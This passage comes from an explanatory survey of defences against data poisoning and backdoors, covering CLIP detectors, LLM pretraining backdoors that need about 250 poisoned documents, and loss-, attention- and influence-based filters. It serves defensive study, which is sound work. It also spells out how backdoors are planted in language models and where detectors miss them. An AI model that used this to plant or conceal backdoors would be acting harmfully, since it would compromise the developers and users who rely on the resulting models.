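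Raising *k* to 4 extends each poisoned sample's neighbourhood beyond the poisoned group to clean samples, and the poisoned samples again get the highest scores. The margin is much narrower for SLOF than for the k-distance, because two of each poisoned sample's four neighbours are also poisoned and have equally large k-distances, which pulls the average ratio towards 1.

### A test on image-caption data

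*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores on CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Training moves a picture's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The data has no classes, so an inspector can't check it class by class.

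The experiments mainly used CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, of which 2.3 million pairs were still available to download. The basic attack added a small patch of black and white pixels to some pictures and gave them captions such as "a photo of a banana". Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough to make the model classify every test picture with the patch as a banana.

The detector works as follows:

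1. The inspector trains CLIP on the suspect data.
2. For each picture, the inspector draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs from the dataset.
3. The inspector measures the distances from the picture's features to those of the pictures and captions in the batch.
4. The inspector calculates a score from the nearest neighbours, normally with *k* = 16.

Huang and colleagues compared the k-distance and SLOF with two related scores. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. *Dimensionality-aware outlier detection* (DAO) is a version of SLOF that raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID.

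The table shows the AUC of each score against the patch trigger. The last column gives the calculated average number of poisoned pictures per batch.

| Poisoning rate | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID | Poisoned pictures per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9975 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 0.9929 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.6982 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0029 | 20 |
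| 5% | 1.0000 | 0.9987 | 0.9966 | 0.0001 | 102 |
| 10% | 0.9539 | 0.6300 | 0.6488 | 0.0118 | 205 |
| 10%, *k* = 256 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.0000 | 205 |

At the lowest rate, a poisoned picture is the only poisoned one in its batch about 81% of the time, so all its neighbours are clean and far away. Huang and colleagues used random batches to save time, but the batches also separate the poisoned pictures from one another. In the full dataset, each of the 230 poisoned pictures could have 16 poisoned neighbours.

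At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch contains about 205 poisoned pictures, and the same thing happens as in the toy example. SLOF and DAO fall most of the way to chance, while the k-distance falls much less. With *k* = 256, the neighbourhood is usually larger than the poisoned group, and all three scores recover.

The number of poisoned neighbours doesn't fully explain the change. A poisoned picture could already have 16 poisoned neighbours in a batch at the 1% rate, and certainly at 5%, yet the k-distance still ranked the samples perfectly. The poisoned pictures must have been further from each other than clean pictures usually are from their neighbours, which fits Huang and colleagues' description of the poisoned region as less dense than the clean ones. That region apparently became dense enough to affect the scores between 5% and 10%. This comparison used only one trigger, and a different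 trigger could form a tighter group at a lower rate.

### A score that reverses

When 0.01% of the samples were poisoned, LID separated poisoned pictures from clean ones almost perfectly, but at 1% its ranking was almost completely reversed. With 10% poison and *k* = 256, its AUC was 0.0000, so practically every poisoned picture scored as less suspicious than every clean one.

The usual estimate of LID shows how this can happen. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

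$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

With *k* = 3, a clean sample with neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 has an LID of 3.3. An isolated poisoned sample might have neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10. These are all about equally far away, so the neighbour count jumps from zero to three within a short distance, and the LID is 19. A poisoned sample with two poisoned neighbours might have distances of 0.5, 1 and 10. Its LID is 0.6, well below that of the clean sample.

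As with the perplexity filter, flagging the opposite end of the scale would help only if the inspector knew which end to flag, and here that depends on the unknown poisoning rate. Even flagging both ends would fail when LID scores barely separate poisoned samples from clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this was true of five of the other triggers that Huang and colleagues tested, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.61, close to random guessing.

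The k-distance is a much safer choice because a large *k* works at both low and high poisoning rates. Huang and colleagues found that its results hardly changed between *k* = 16 and *k* = 256 at low rates, so an inspector who doesn't know the rate loses little by starting with the larger value. They still consider 16 a sensible default because poisoning 5% of a web-scale dataset would be very expensive.

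### What the scan costs and what it removes

Scanning CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. This excludes training the CLIP model that supplies the features, which took about 100 processor-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors. An inspector who was going to train the model anyway has to train twice, once for inspection and again for the final model.

A detector with a very high AUC still produces many false alarms when poison is rare. For the patch trigger at a 0.01% poisoning rate, SLOF could catch 95% of the poisoned pairs with a false positive rate of 0.25%. In a set of 2.3 million pairs, it would catch about 218 poisoned pairs and flag about 5,750 clean ones. Someone checking the flagged pairs for proof of an attack would find only about one poisoned pair in every 27.

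The false alarms matter less when the goal is to clean a dataset. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Many of the discarded pairs were worthless anyway, such as placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available.

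The attack success rate fell below 1% for six of the eight backdoor attacks in this experiment. It was still 9.6% for a trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture, and 15.0% for a combination of three triggers with different targets.

Clean-label poison was harder to detect. The attacker put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, at a poisoning rate of 0.07%. Catching 95% of these pairs would have meant flagging more than 11% of the clean ones. Removing 10% of the data must therefore have left at least 80 poisoned pairs. The attack success rate still fell from 95% to zero, apparently because too few poisoned pairs remained for the attack to work.

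The results also depend on the network that processes the images. Most of the figures above come from ResNet-50, an older design. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, SLOF had a false positive rate of 22.9% and the k-distance had a rate of 6.2% when each caught 95% of the pictures with the patch. Huang and colleagues suggest inspecting the data with a ResNet and then training whichever network the developer wants.

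Later tests by other researchers gave weaker results. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran DAO on CC3M against nine attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Its average AUC was 0.929, and catching all the poison required flagging an average of 7.85% of the clean pairs. These figures are hard to interpret because some contradict each other. For a trigger blended into the whole picture, they report an AUC of 0.845 and a false positive rate of 3.3% with all the poison caught, but a detector that catches all the poison at that false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.967.

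In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector they call Detect-CLIP, apparently the same local-density method, on 19 attacks. It caught only 7.4% of the poisoned samples and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The features may explain this poor result. Li and colleagues wanted to filter data before training, using public image and text encoders that had never seen the poison. If they ran Detect-CLIP on those encoders, a small patch would hardly have changed a picture's features, so the poisoned pictures would not have stood apart from the others.

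### A backdoor that nobody planted

When Huang and colleagues scanned the unpoisoned CC3M dataset, they manually inspected the images with the highest DAO scores. Several were near-copies of one image with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The dataset contained 798 of these copies, or about 0.03% of the total, which is three times the poisoning rate at which the deliberate patch attack worked. A random batch of 2,048 pairs would contain fewer than one of them on average, so each appeared isolated despite their number.

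Huang and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the picture as a trigger by searching for a pattern that would make the model match other images to the caption. When they added this pattern to ImageNet pictures, the model matched 92.4% of them to the birthday cake caption. They repeated the search on a public model trained on CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind, and reached 98.9%.

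A search like this can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model without any backdoor. Two check runs with "a photo of great white shark" as the target produced patterns that worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the birthday-cake search started from an actual picture of the cake while the shark searches started from random noise, and two searches are a small sample. Still, the gap is wide, and 798 near-copies with one caption are the kind of data that would teach a model to link a pattern to that caption.

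There is no sign that anyone meant to attack CC3M. A stock-image site may have published many versions of the same drawing. A working trigger in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked it. Counting identical captions would have been enough to find this trigger, without any model.

### How few documents an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack mainly by the poisoning rate, which suggests that an attacker needs more samples to poison a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for language model pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two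 smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, enough to make the text visibly worse.

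The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data.

The experiments used only three counts of poisoned documents, so the final results can't show whether the threshold is exactly constant. The threshold could have risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing any outcome. The measurements during training are better evidence. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, and their curves overlapped closely in the runs with 500.

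Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A curve they fitted to these results implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They warn that many other curves would fit the data equally well.

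The count stayed nearly constant only under certain conditions:

- **Even spread.** The poisoned samples were scattered at random through the training data. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data mostly erased the backdoor.
- **Low density.** Each training step contained few poisoned samples. When they made up a large part of a step, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.
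- **Fixed training settings.** In one fine-tuning experiment, the number of samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell to a sixteenth.
- **Simple behaviour.** The models learned to produce gibberish, change language or comply with requests they would normally refuse. A more complicated behaviour might need more samples.

The pretraining results also come from models that had not yet gone through later stages of training. When Souly and colleagues took a poisoned model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to answer German questions in English, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. This training directly countered the backdoor behavior. Ordinary safety training may do less, because developers don't know which behavior to train against.

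*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that attack success rose with model size, from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, in every setting it tested, with no sign of levelling off. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these two studies, and it is unknown whether the pattern continues at that scale.

### When one sample is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can plant a backdoor in some simple models. In data with many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to every clean sample. A poisoned sample far out in that direction strongly influences how the model responds to the direction, and the clean samples do little to cancel this influence. The attacker then triggers the backdoor by shifting an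 input in the same direction.

The proof covers linear classifiers, linear regression and a restricted kind of neural network. The network must use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and have no constant terms. It must also be very wide, and training must not move its weights far from their random starting values.

The attacker must know how large the clean samples can be, how many there are, and how the developer trains the model, but doesn't need to see any of the clean data. For neural networks, the attacker also needs a limit on how fast the output can change near the poisoned sample. For linear regression, the attacker must be able to query the finished model.

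Under the conditions of the proof, an inspector should be able to find the poisoned sample easily, although Peinemann and colleagues did not study this. The sample's length, meaning its distance from zero, has to grow almost in proportion to the number of clean samples. For a linear classifier with 1,000 training samples of 784 numbers each, the size of an MNIST digit, the formula requires a poisoned sample more than 100 times as long as the longest clean one, so sorting the data by length would put it at the top.

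Much shorter samples also worked in the experiments. On three of seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 reduced to vehicles and animals, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean one. A sample pointing in a random direction would still look like noise among photographs, though perhaps not among rows of measurements. The trigger for CIFAR-10 was about four times as long as the longest clean picture.

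In one special case, accuracy tests on clean data cannot detect the poison in a linear model. If some input is always zero in the clean data, such as a pixel that is always black, the attacker can place the poison there. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned model then gives exactly the same answers on clean data as a model trained without the poison. A table of each pixel's values would still expose the attack, because a single bright value would appear in a column of zeros.

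### What a fixed number means for inspection

Suppose an attacker always plants 250 samples, whatever the size of the dataset. The table shows how three kinds of test change as the dataset grows. The "cell" could be a region of a map or a common word. The "gap" is the one that guarantees success in the proof for spectral signatures, assuming the whole dataset is a single class.

| Clean samples | Poisoning rate | Excess in a cell with 0.1% of the clean samples | Gap in the spectral proof | Poisoned samples in a batch of 2,048 |
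|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 79 standard deviations | 15 standard deviations | 51 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 7.9 standard deviations | 155 standard deviations | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 0.8 standard deviations | 1,549 standard deviations | 0.005 |

Tests that depend on the share of poisoned samples, such as the search for crowded positions, get worse as the dataset grows. Reading a random selection of the data also stops working. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens made up of 1,000-token documents, an inspector who reads 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

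Exact matching doesn't depend on the share in this way. If a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, 250 copies are just as unusual among 100 million documents as among 10,000. But the list of harmless candidates grows with the dataset. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a dataset ten times as large contains roughly ten times as many different words that reach a given count.

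The inspector can shorten the list by checking what follows each phrase. In the pretraining experiments, every copy of the trigger came just before a long stretch of gibberish, to which a language model would assign an extremely low probability. Souly and colleagues did not test filtering phrases by the probability of the text that follows them, and such a filter would not detect a trigger that leads to fluent text.

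Local-density scores can work better when the share of poisoned samples falls, because poisoned samples that are rare in a batch have no poisoned neighbours. But these scores need a model that has learned the trigger, and the number of unusual clean samples grows with the dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, someone inspecting 100 million samples would flag 250,000 clean ones to find at most 250 poisoned ones. If only one sample is poisoned, no search for repeated patterns can find it, so the inspector has to rely on the sample itself being unusual.

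Detectors that adjust to the amount of poison also do worse when less of the data is poisoned. The filter by Li and colleagues looks for repeated text and for pictures whose captions don't match those of similar pictures, and it automatically sets how much data to remove. It worked well against an attack called BadCLIP++ when 20% of the data was poisoned, but it missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%.

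*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once similar clean data is added, so developers can't count on clean data to weaken an attack.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share, an inspector should judge a filter by how many it leaves behind. To cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, the number that failed in the pretraining experiments, a filter has to catch 60% of them. If the attacker plants 1,000, the filter has to catch 90%, although 1,000 copies of a phrase are also easier to notice. In one attack on image-caption data, Li and colleagues caught 91% of the poisoned samples, and the ones they missed still gave the attacker a success rate of 79%. Removing all the poison reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

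## Can the way a model learns a sample give poison away?

Feature clustering examines a model after training has finished, but the training itself also leaves evidence. A model goes through its training data many times, and each complete pass is an *epoch*. After every epoch, an inspector can record how well the model has learned each sample. The usual measure is the sample's *loss*. If a classifier gives a sample's label a probability of *p*, then

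$$\text{loss} = -\ln p.$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

### Why poisoned samples often have a low loss

Because a trigger such as the white square is easy to learn, the loss of poisoned pictures usually falls early in training.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a method from 2021, relies on this. As *Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes it, ABL trains a model for 20 epochs and sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains the model further on the rest and finally makes the model unlearn the 1%. The 1% doesn't have to include all the poison, because it only needs enough for the model to unlearn the backdoor.

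Poisoned samples don't always have lower losses than clean ones. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, compared the losses of clean and poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, using a white square as the backdoor trigger. When the trigger worked on pictures of any class, the poisoned pictures always had the lower loss. When it worked only on pictures from one chosen class, the two groups overlapped and the poisoned pictures often had the higher loss. In the second case, the model had to learn a combination of the square and the picture's content, which is harder than learning the square alone.

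The pattern reversed for Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates typical features of the target class. Its poisoned pictures had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training. *RPP* (2026) shows that this undermines ABL, which in its tests found 86.4% of the poison in a basic patch attack but only 1.8% in Narcissus, where it also flagged 2.8% of the clean samples. A picture that ABL flagged in the Narcissus test was therefore less likely to be poisoned than one chosen at random.

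Clean samples can also be easy to learn, such as an image of an aeroplane against a plain blue sky, and some end up with losses as low as those of poisoned samples.

### Concentrating the poison in smaller subsets

HARVEY, the method proposed in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deals with this overlap by deliberately training a model that is good at recognising the trigger and bad at everything else. It needs no clean reference set and works as follows:

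1. The inspector trains a network on all the data for 20 epochs and selects the half of the samples with the lowest loss. If this half contains all the poison, its poisoning rate is twice that of the full dataset.
2. The inspector trains a new network on the selected half for ten epochs, then trains it for one epoch to give wrong answers on the other half.
3. The inspector runs this network on the whole dataset and marks a sample as suspicious if its label gets a probability above 50%. The half of the suspicious samples with the lowest loss becomes the training material for the next round. There are 20 rounds.
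4. After the last round, the suspicious group still contains many clean samples of the target class. The network from the first round can tell most of these from the poison, so the inspector uses it to return them to the clean data.
5. The inspector trains the final model on the clean data.

HARVEY replaces the usual loss with *reverse cross-entropy*, which simplifies to *C*(1 − *p*), where *C* is a constant and *p* is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. This loss ranges from 0 to *C*, so its midpoint always corresponds to a probability of 50%. The usual loss has no upper limit, so there is no obvious place to divide the samples. When the researchers used the usual loss, HARVEY discarded too many clean samples, and the final model's accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in four attacks.

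In the main tests on CIFAR-10, five attacks poisoned 10% of the data and a clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class. With a ResNet-18, HARVEY found 98.5% to 100% of the poison, and retraining brought every attack's success rate below 2%. Accuracy averaged 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without the defence.

HARVEY was worse at keeping clean samples. In the basic patch attack, only 55.7% of the pictures it discarded were poisoned. The rest were almost 4,000 clean pictures, about 9% of all the clean ones. Accuracy fell only slightly because CIFAR-10 has many similar pictures of each class.

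*Two Sides of the Same Coin* also reports success at a poisoning rate of 20% and at rates below 10%. Very low rates should be harder, because if 0.1% of the data is poisoned, the half selected in the first step contains at most 0.2% poison, and the second network at first learns almost entirely from clean pictures.

The whole procedure, including the final training, took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor, compared with 31 minutes for ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, it took 5.7 hours instead of 3.2.

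Duplicates can mislead HARVEY because a model also learns a repeated clean picture quickly. When the researchers filled part of the target class with copies of one clean aeroplane, the F1 score for detecting poison fell from 72–85% to 53–66%. The extra errors were mostly false alarms, and no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. Real datasets often contain many near-copies, such as the birthday cakes in CC3M, so an inspector should remove duplicates before using loss to find poison.

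The same researchers later moved away from separating the two groups precisely. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, report that HARVEY fails against an attack in which some triggered pictures keep their correct labels. The attack still succeeded at least half the time.

Their newer method, ABCS, selects samples to keep rather than samples to remove. It uses *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it is nearly certain of one. The model soon becomes certain about poisoned samples, so their total entropy over several epochs is low. ABCS keeps the samples with the highest totals, such as the top 40% or 50% of the dataset. This discards easy clean samples along with the poison, but Zhao and Wressnegger argue that how informative the samples are matters more than how many there are. On CIFAR-10,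 ABCS kept the success rates of all eight attacks below 50% and lost less than five percentage points of accuracy.

### Following the loss over time

Gao and colleagues avoid having to decide whether poison has a high or a low loss. Their method, Telltale, looks for samples whose loss changes in an unusual way from epoch to epoch:

1. The inspector trains a model normally and records every sample's loss after each epoch.
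2. When the loss on separate validation data stops changing much, the inspector continues training for a set number of epochs and keeps only the losses from this last stage. In one run of 120 epochs, these were the losses from epoch 93 onwards.
3. A small neural network compresses each sample's series of losses into fewer numbers.
4. A Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of waves, converts these numbers into the strengths and positions of the waves.
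5. DBSCAN, the density-based clustering algorithm used in CCA-UD, groups the samples and separates out the poisoned ones.

Waves can show differences between series of losses that have the same average. Losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 average the same as losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, but the first series alternates quickly and the second changes slowly. Telltale applies the transform after the compression, so its waves don't correspond directly to changes between epochs.

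On CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poison in four dirty-label attacks at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%, with false positive rates of at most 0.23%. Its performance hardly changed when Gao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of a patch attack between 0.5% and 5%. It also found 97.4% of the poison when the trigger worked only on pictures of one class.

The Narcissus test was harder, with only 25 poisoned pictures among 50,000. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures, a false positive rate of 0.61%. The run took 400 epochs of training.

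Telltale needs only a loss for each sample, so it can inspect data without classes. Gao and colleagues tested it on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. They poisoned 1% of the pictures by adding a white square and changing their age labels to 50. Telltale found all the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

The paper's abstract states that Telltale always found at least 95.52% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of the clean samples, but some of the paper's results fall outside these limits. Telltale found 94.65% of the poison in one set of audio recordings, and it flagged 1.24% of the pictures (about 620) in an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10.

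Telltale also depends heavily on each of its steps. Without the compression, its false positive rate in one test rose to 35.3%, and without the Fourier transform it rose to 40.1%. With k-means instead of DBSCAN, it flagged about half of an unpoisoned dataset.

Many of Telltale's false alarms were unusual clean samples. In two of the attacks, the trained model misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged. Such pictures may be blurred, mislabelled or rare. At least 60% of the poisoned pictures that Telltale missed did not get the attacker's label from the model, so the model had apparently not learned the trigger from them.

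### Making ordinary content hard to learn

Telltale leaves the training unchanged. *Confusion training*, the method Qi and colleagues proposed for making poison stand out, changes it. Gao and colleagues describe the idea as follows:

1. The inspector takes a clean reference set and gives its samples random labels.
2. The inspector trains a model on a mixture of these samples and the suspect data.
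3. The inspector flags suspect samples whose labels the model still predicts correctly.

The random labels in the reference set contradict what the model would normally learn. The suspect data trains it to label aeroplanes "aeroplane", while the reference set trains it to label them "frog" or "truck". But no picture in the reference set contains the white square, so the random labels don't contradict the link between the square and "aeroplane". A model that has learned only this link can predict the labels of the poisoned samples but has to guess the rest.

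With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives the right label for about one clean sample in ten. Gao and colleagues found that confusion training flagged 6.59% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, or about 3,300 pictures. The model might also label particularly easy clean samples correctly if it can learn them despite the contradictions.

The method requires at least one extra training run and clean samples that contain no trigger. It also depends on the trigger differing from ordinary content. It caught 96.8% of the poison at a poisoning rate of 2% when the trigger was a patch that worked on only one class, but just 12% of the Narcissus poison at a rate of 0.05%. Confusing the model about the normal features of a class probably also weakens a trigger that imitates those features.

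### Tracing each sample's influence

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each training step, an algorithm calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the loss of each sample in a small batch, then applies the average change. If *θ* stands for the parameters, *η* for the learning rate, *b* for the batch size and *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> for the loss of sample *i*, the update in its simplest form is

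$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell_i.$$

Each term in the sum is one sample's contribution. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks these contributions during training to find clean-label poison. It adapts taint tracking, a security technique that follows suspicious data through a running program. PoisonSpot attributes harmful influence on the model to individual samples and marks the high-risk ones for removal.

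Comparing how samples change a model's parameters could reveal poison where labels and losses look normal. Two poisoned images of aeroplanes may look as different as any other two, but their shared trigger should push some of the same parameters in the same direction.

For a network with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training samples, recording one number per parameter for every sample would produce 550 billion numbers per epoch, or about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes each. PoisonSpot therefore concentrates on the most sensitive parameters.

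Clean samples also differ greatly in how much they influence a model. A rare picture can have a large effect because the model can learn the same thing from few others. In an outside test on CIFAR-10, *Checkerboard* (2026) found that this variation made a clean-label attack hard for PoisonSpot to detect. Even with 5% clean data as a baseline, PoisonSpot caught 5% of the poison and flagged 73.84% of the clean samples.

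### Attention concentrated on a trigger

Models that answer questions about pictures offer a more direct clue. Such a model divides a picture into small tiles and gives each an *attention weight*, which determines how much the tile contributes to the next word of the answer. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small patch used as a trigger receives most of this weight in some of the model's layers.

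They measure the concentration with entropy. If tile *t* has an attention weight of *a*<sub>t</sub> and the weights add up to 1, then

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t.$$

LLaVA-v1.5, one of the models tested, uses 576 tiles. Equal weights would give an entropy of 6.4. If one tile had half the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 3.9.

Their method, BYE, fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and calculates this entropy in every layer for each sample, just as the model begins its answer. It keeps the layers where the values form two clearly separate groups and averages each sample's entropy over those layers. It then divides the samples into two groups by their averages, removes the group with the lower entropy, and fine-tunes the model again on the rest. BYE needs no clean reference set, but the developer must fine-tune the model twice. Rong and colleagues used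 four GPUs for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Each test poisoned 10% of a set of 6,218 science questions with pictures, using one of three kinds of patch. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Trigger | True positive rate | Share of flagged samples that were poisoned | False positive rate | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
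| Black square in the centre | 94.7% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Black square in a random position | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.8% | 0.19% |
| Checkerboard patch in the centre | 95.8% | 80.1% | 2.6% | 0.04% |

Moving the square made little difference. The checkerboard caused more false alarms, but BYE still found nearly all the poisoned samples. Several patches in one picture spread the attention out and were somewhat harder to detect, with BYE catching 88.6% of the poisoned samples.

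The results also varied between datasets. With the central square, the true positive rate ranged from 80.3% to 99.8% across four datasets and two models. BYE reduced attack success to at most 1.4% on LLaVA-v1.5, but the attack still succeeded 6.9% to 12.4% of the time on InternVL2.5.

Clean samples can also have concentrated attention. A question about the number on a distant bus, for example, should direct most of the attention to a few tiles. If a dataset mixes such questions with ones about whole scenes, the clean samples could split into two groups, and BYE would remove the group about small details. BYE might also miss a trigger that covers the whole picture, because the attention would have no single place to concentrate.

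### When a high loss is the warning sign

Loss can also reveal poison in a model that has *not* learned the trigger. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, use this to protect models that classify network traffic or software as harmless or malicious. In the clean-label attacks they consider, the trigger appears only in harmless samples. Their method has five steps:

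1. The inspector uses a decision tree to find the measurements that best separate harmless from malicious samples. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for software.
2. A density-based algorithm groups the samples labelled harmless by these measurements. Poisoned samples tend to end up together because they share the trigger's values.
3. The inspector assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a model on it and all the malicious samples.
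4. The inspector calculates the model's average loss on every other cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, and trains the model again. This continues until the training data includes 80% of the clusters.
5. The inspector discards the remaining clusters or *patches* them by replacing their most important measurements with values from the accepted samples.

A model trained without the poison hasn't learned that the trigger means "harmless", so the poisoned clusters should have a high loss and stay near the end of the queue. The method needs no clean reference set and works with any kind of classifier. It takes about 16 rounds of training, which is practical because security models tend to be small. Severi and colleagues also tried testing how each cluster affects the loss on the others, but this requires training a separate model for every cluster, and some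 datasets had more than 1,000 clusters.

The table shows results for network traffic. The F1 score measures how well the final model recognises malicious traffic when there is no trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding / patching | F1 score, discarding / patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 85.93% / 90.61% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% / 10.95% | 94.84% / 93.19% |
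| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% / 9.75% | 95.43% / 93.37% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% / 9.30% | 87.13% / 92.64% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% / 10.95% | 96.50% / 95.27% |

Discarding clusters stopped the attack almost completely at most poisoning rates, but the F1 score varied widely. Patching gave steadier F1 scores but let more attacks succeed. On software, discarding reduced attack success to between 6% and 21%, while patching failed. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 68.2% of the time after patching and 59.4% without any defence.

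The main weakness of this method is that it can set aside uncommon clean samples. It always sets aside a fifth of the clusters, even in an unpoisoned dataset, and a cluster of harmless traffic from a rarely used program can have a high loss because it resembles nothing else. Severi and colleagues tried a more selective version that removes only clusters whose loss drops unusually sharply once the model trains on them. On network traffic, this raised the F1 score by up to 11 percentage points but left attack success relatively high. On software, it worked better than discarding a fixed share, and attack success was at most 7.03% at all four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 4%.

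## How do the detectors compare when tested side by side?

The detection rates given so far come from separate studies, which used different networks, attacks and poisoning rates, so a detector that found 95% of the poison in one study isn't necessarily better than one that found 80% in another. Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors, including their own, SCR, on the same poisoned datasets.

### How SCR works

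SCR tries to remove everything ordinary from a sample's features and then looks at what is left. It needs a clean reference set, and works as follows:

1. The inspector trains a network on the suspect data and records the features of every suspect and trusted sample.
2. For each suspect sample, the inspector finds the mixture of trusted samples from the same class that comes closest to its features.
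3. The inspector subtracts this mixture, which leaves a remainder.
4. In each class, an algorithm looks for a group of samples whose remainders are all shifted in the same direction.
5. The inspector compares the size of this shift across classes and keeps only the classes where it is unusually large.
6. In those classes, the inspector scores each sample by how far its remainder extends in the shared direction, and flags the high scorers.

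If *h* is the sample's list of features and *h*<sub>j</sub> that of trusted sample *j*, the second step chooses weights *a*<sub>j</sub> that minimise

$$\Big\|h - \sum_j a_j h_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j^2, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

The term with *λ* discourages the mixture from relying on very few trusted samples.

Suppose there are only three features, and the trusted aeroplane pictures include one in the sky at (10, 0, 0) and one on a runway at (0, 10, 0). A clean picture at (7, 3, 0) is a 70:30 mixture of the two and leaves no remainder. Poisoned pictures at (4, 6, 5) and (9, 1, 5) need different mixtures, but both leave a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Subtracting the class average of (5, 5, 0) from every picture would work less well, because the clean aeroplane in the sky is 7.1 units from that average while the first poisoned picture is only 5.2 units away.

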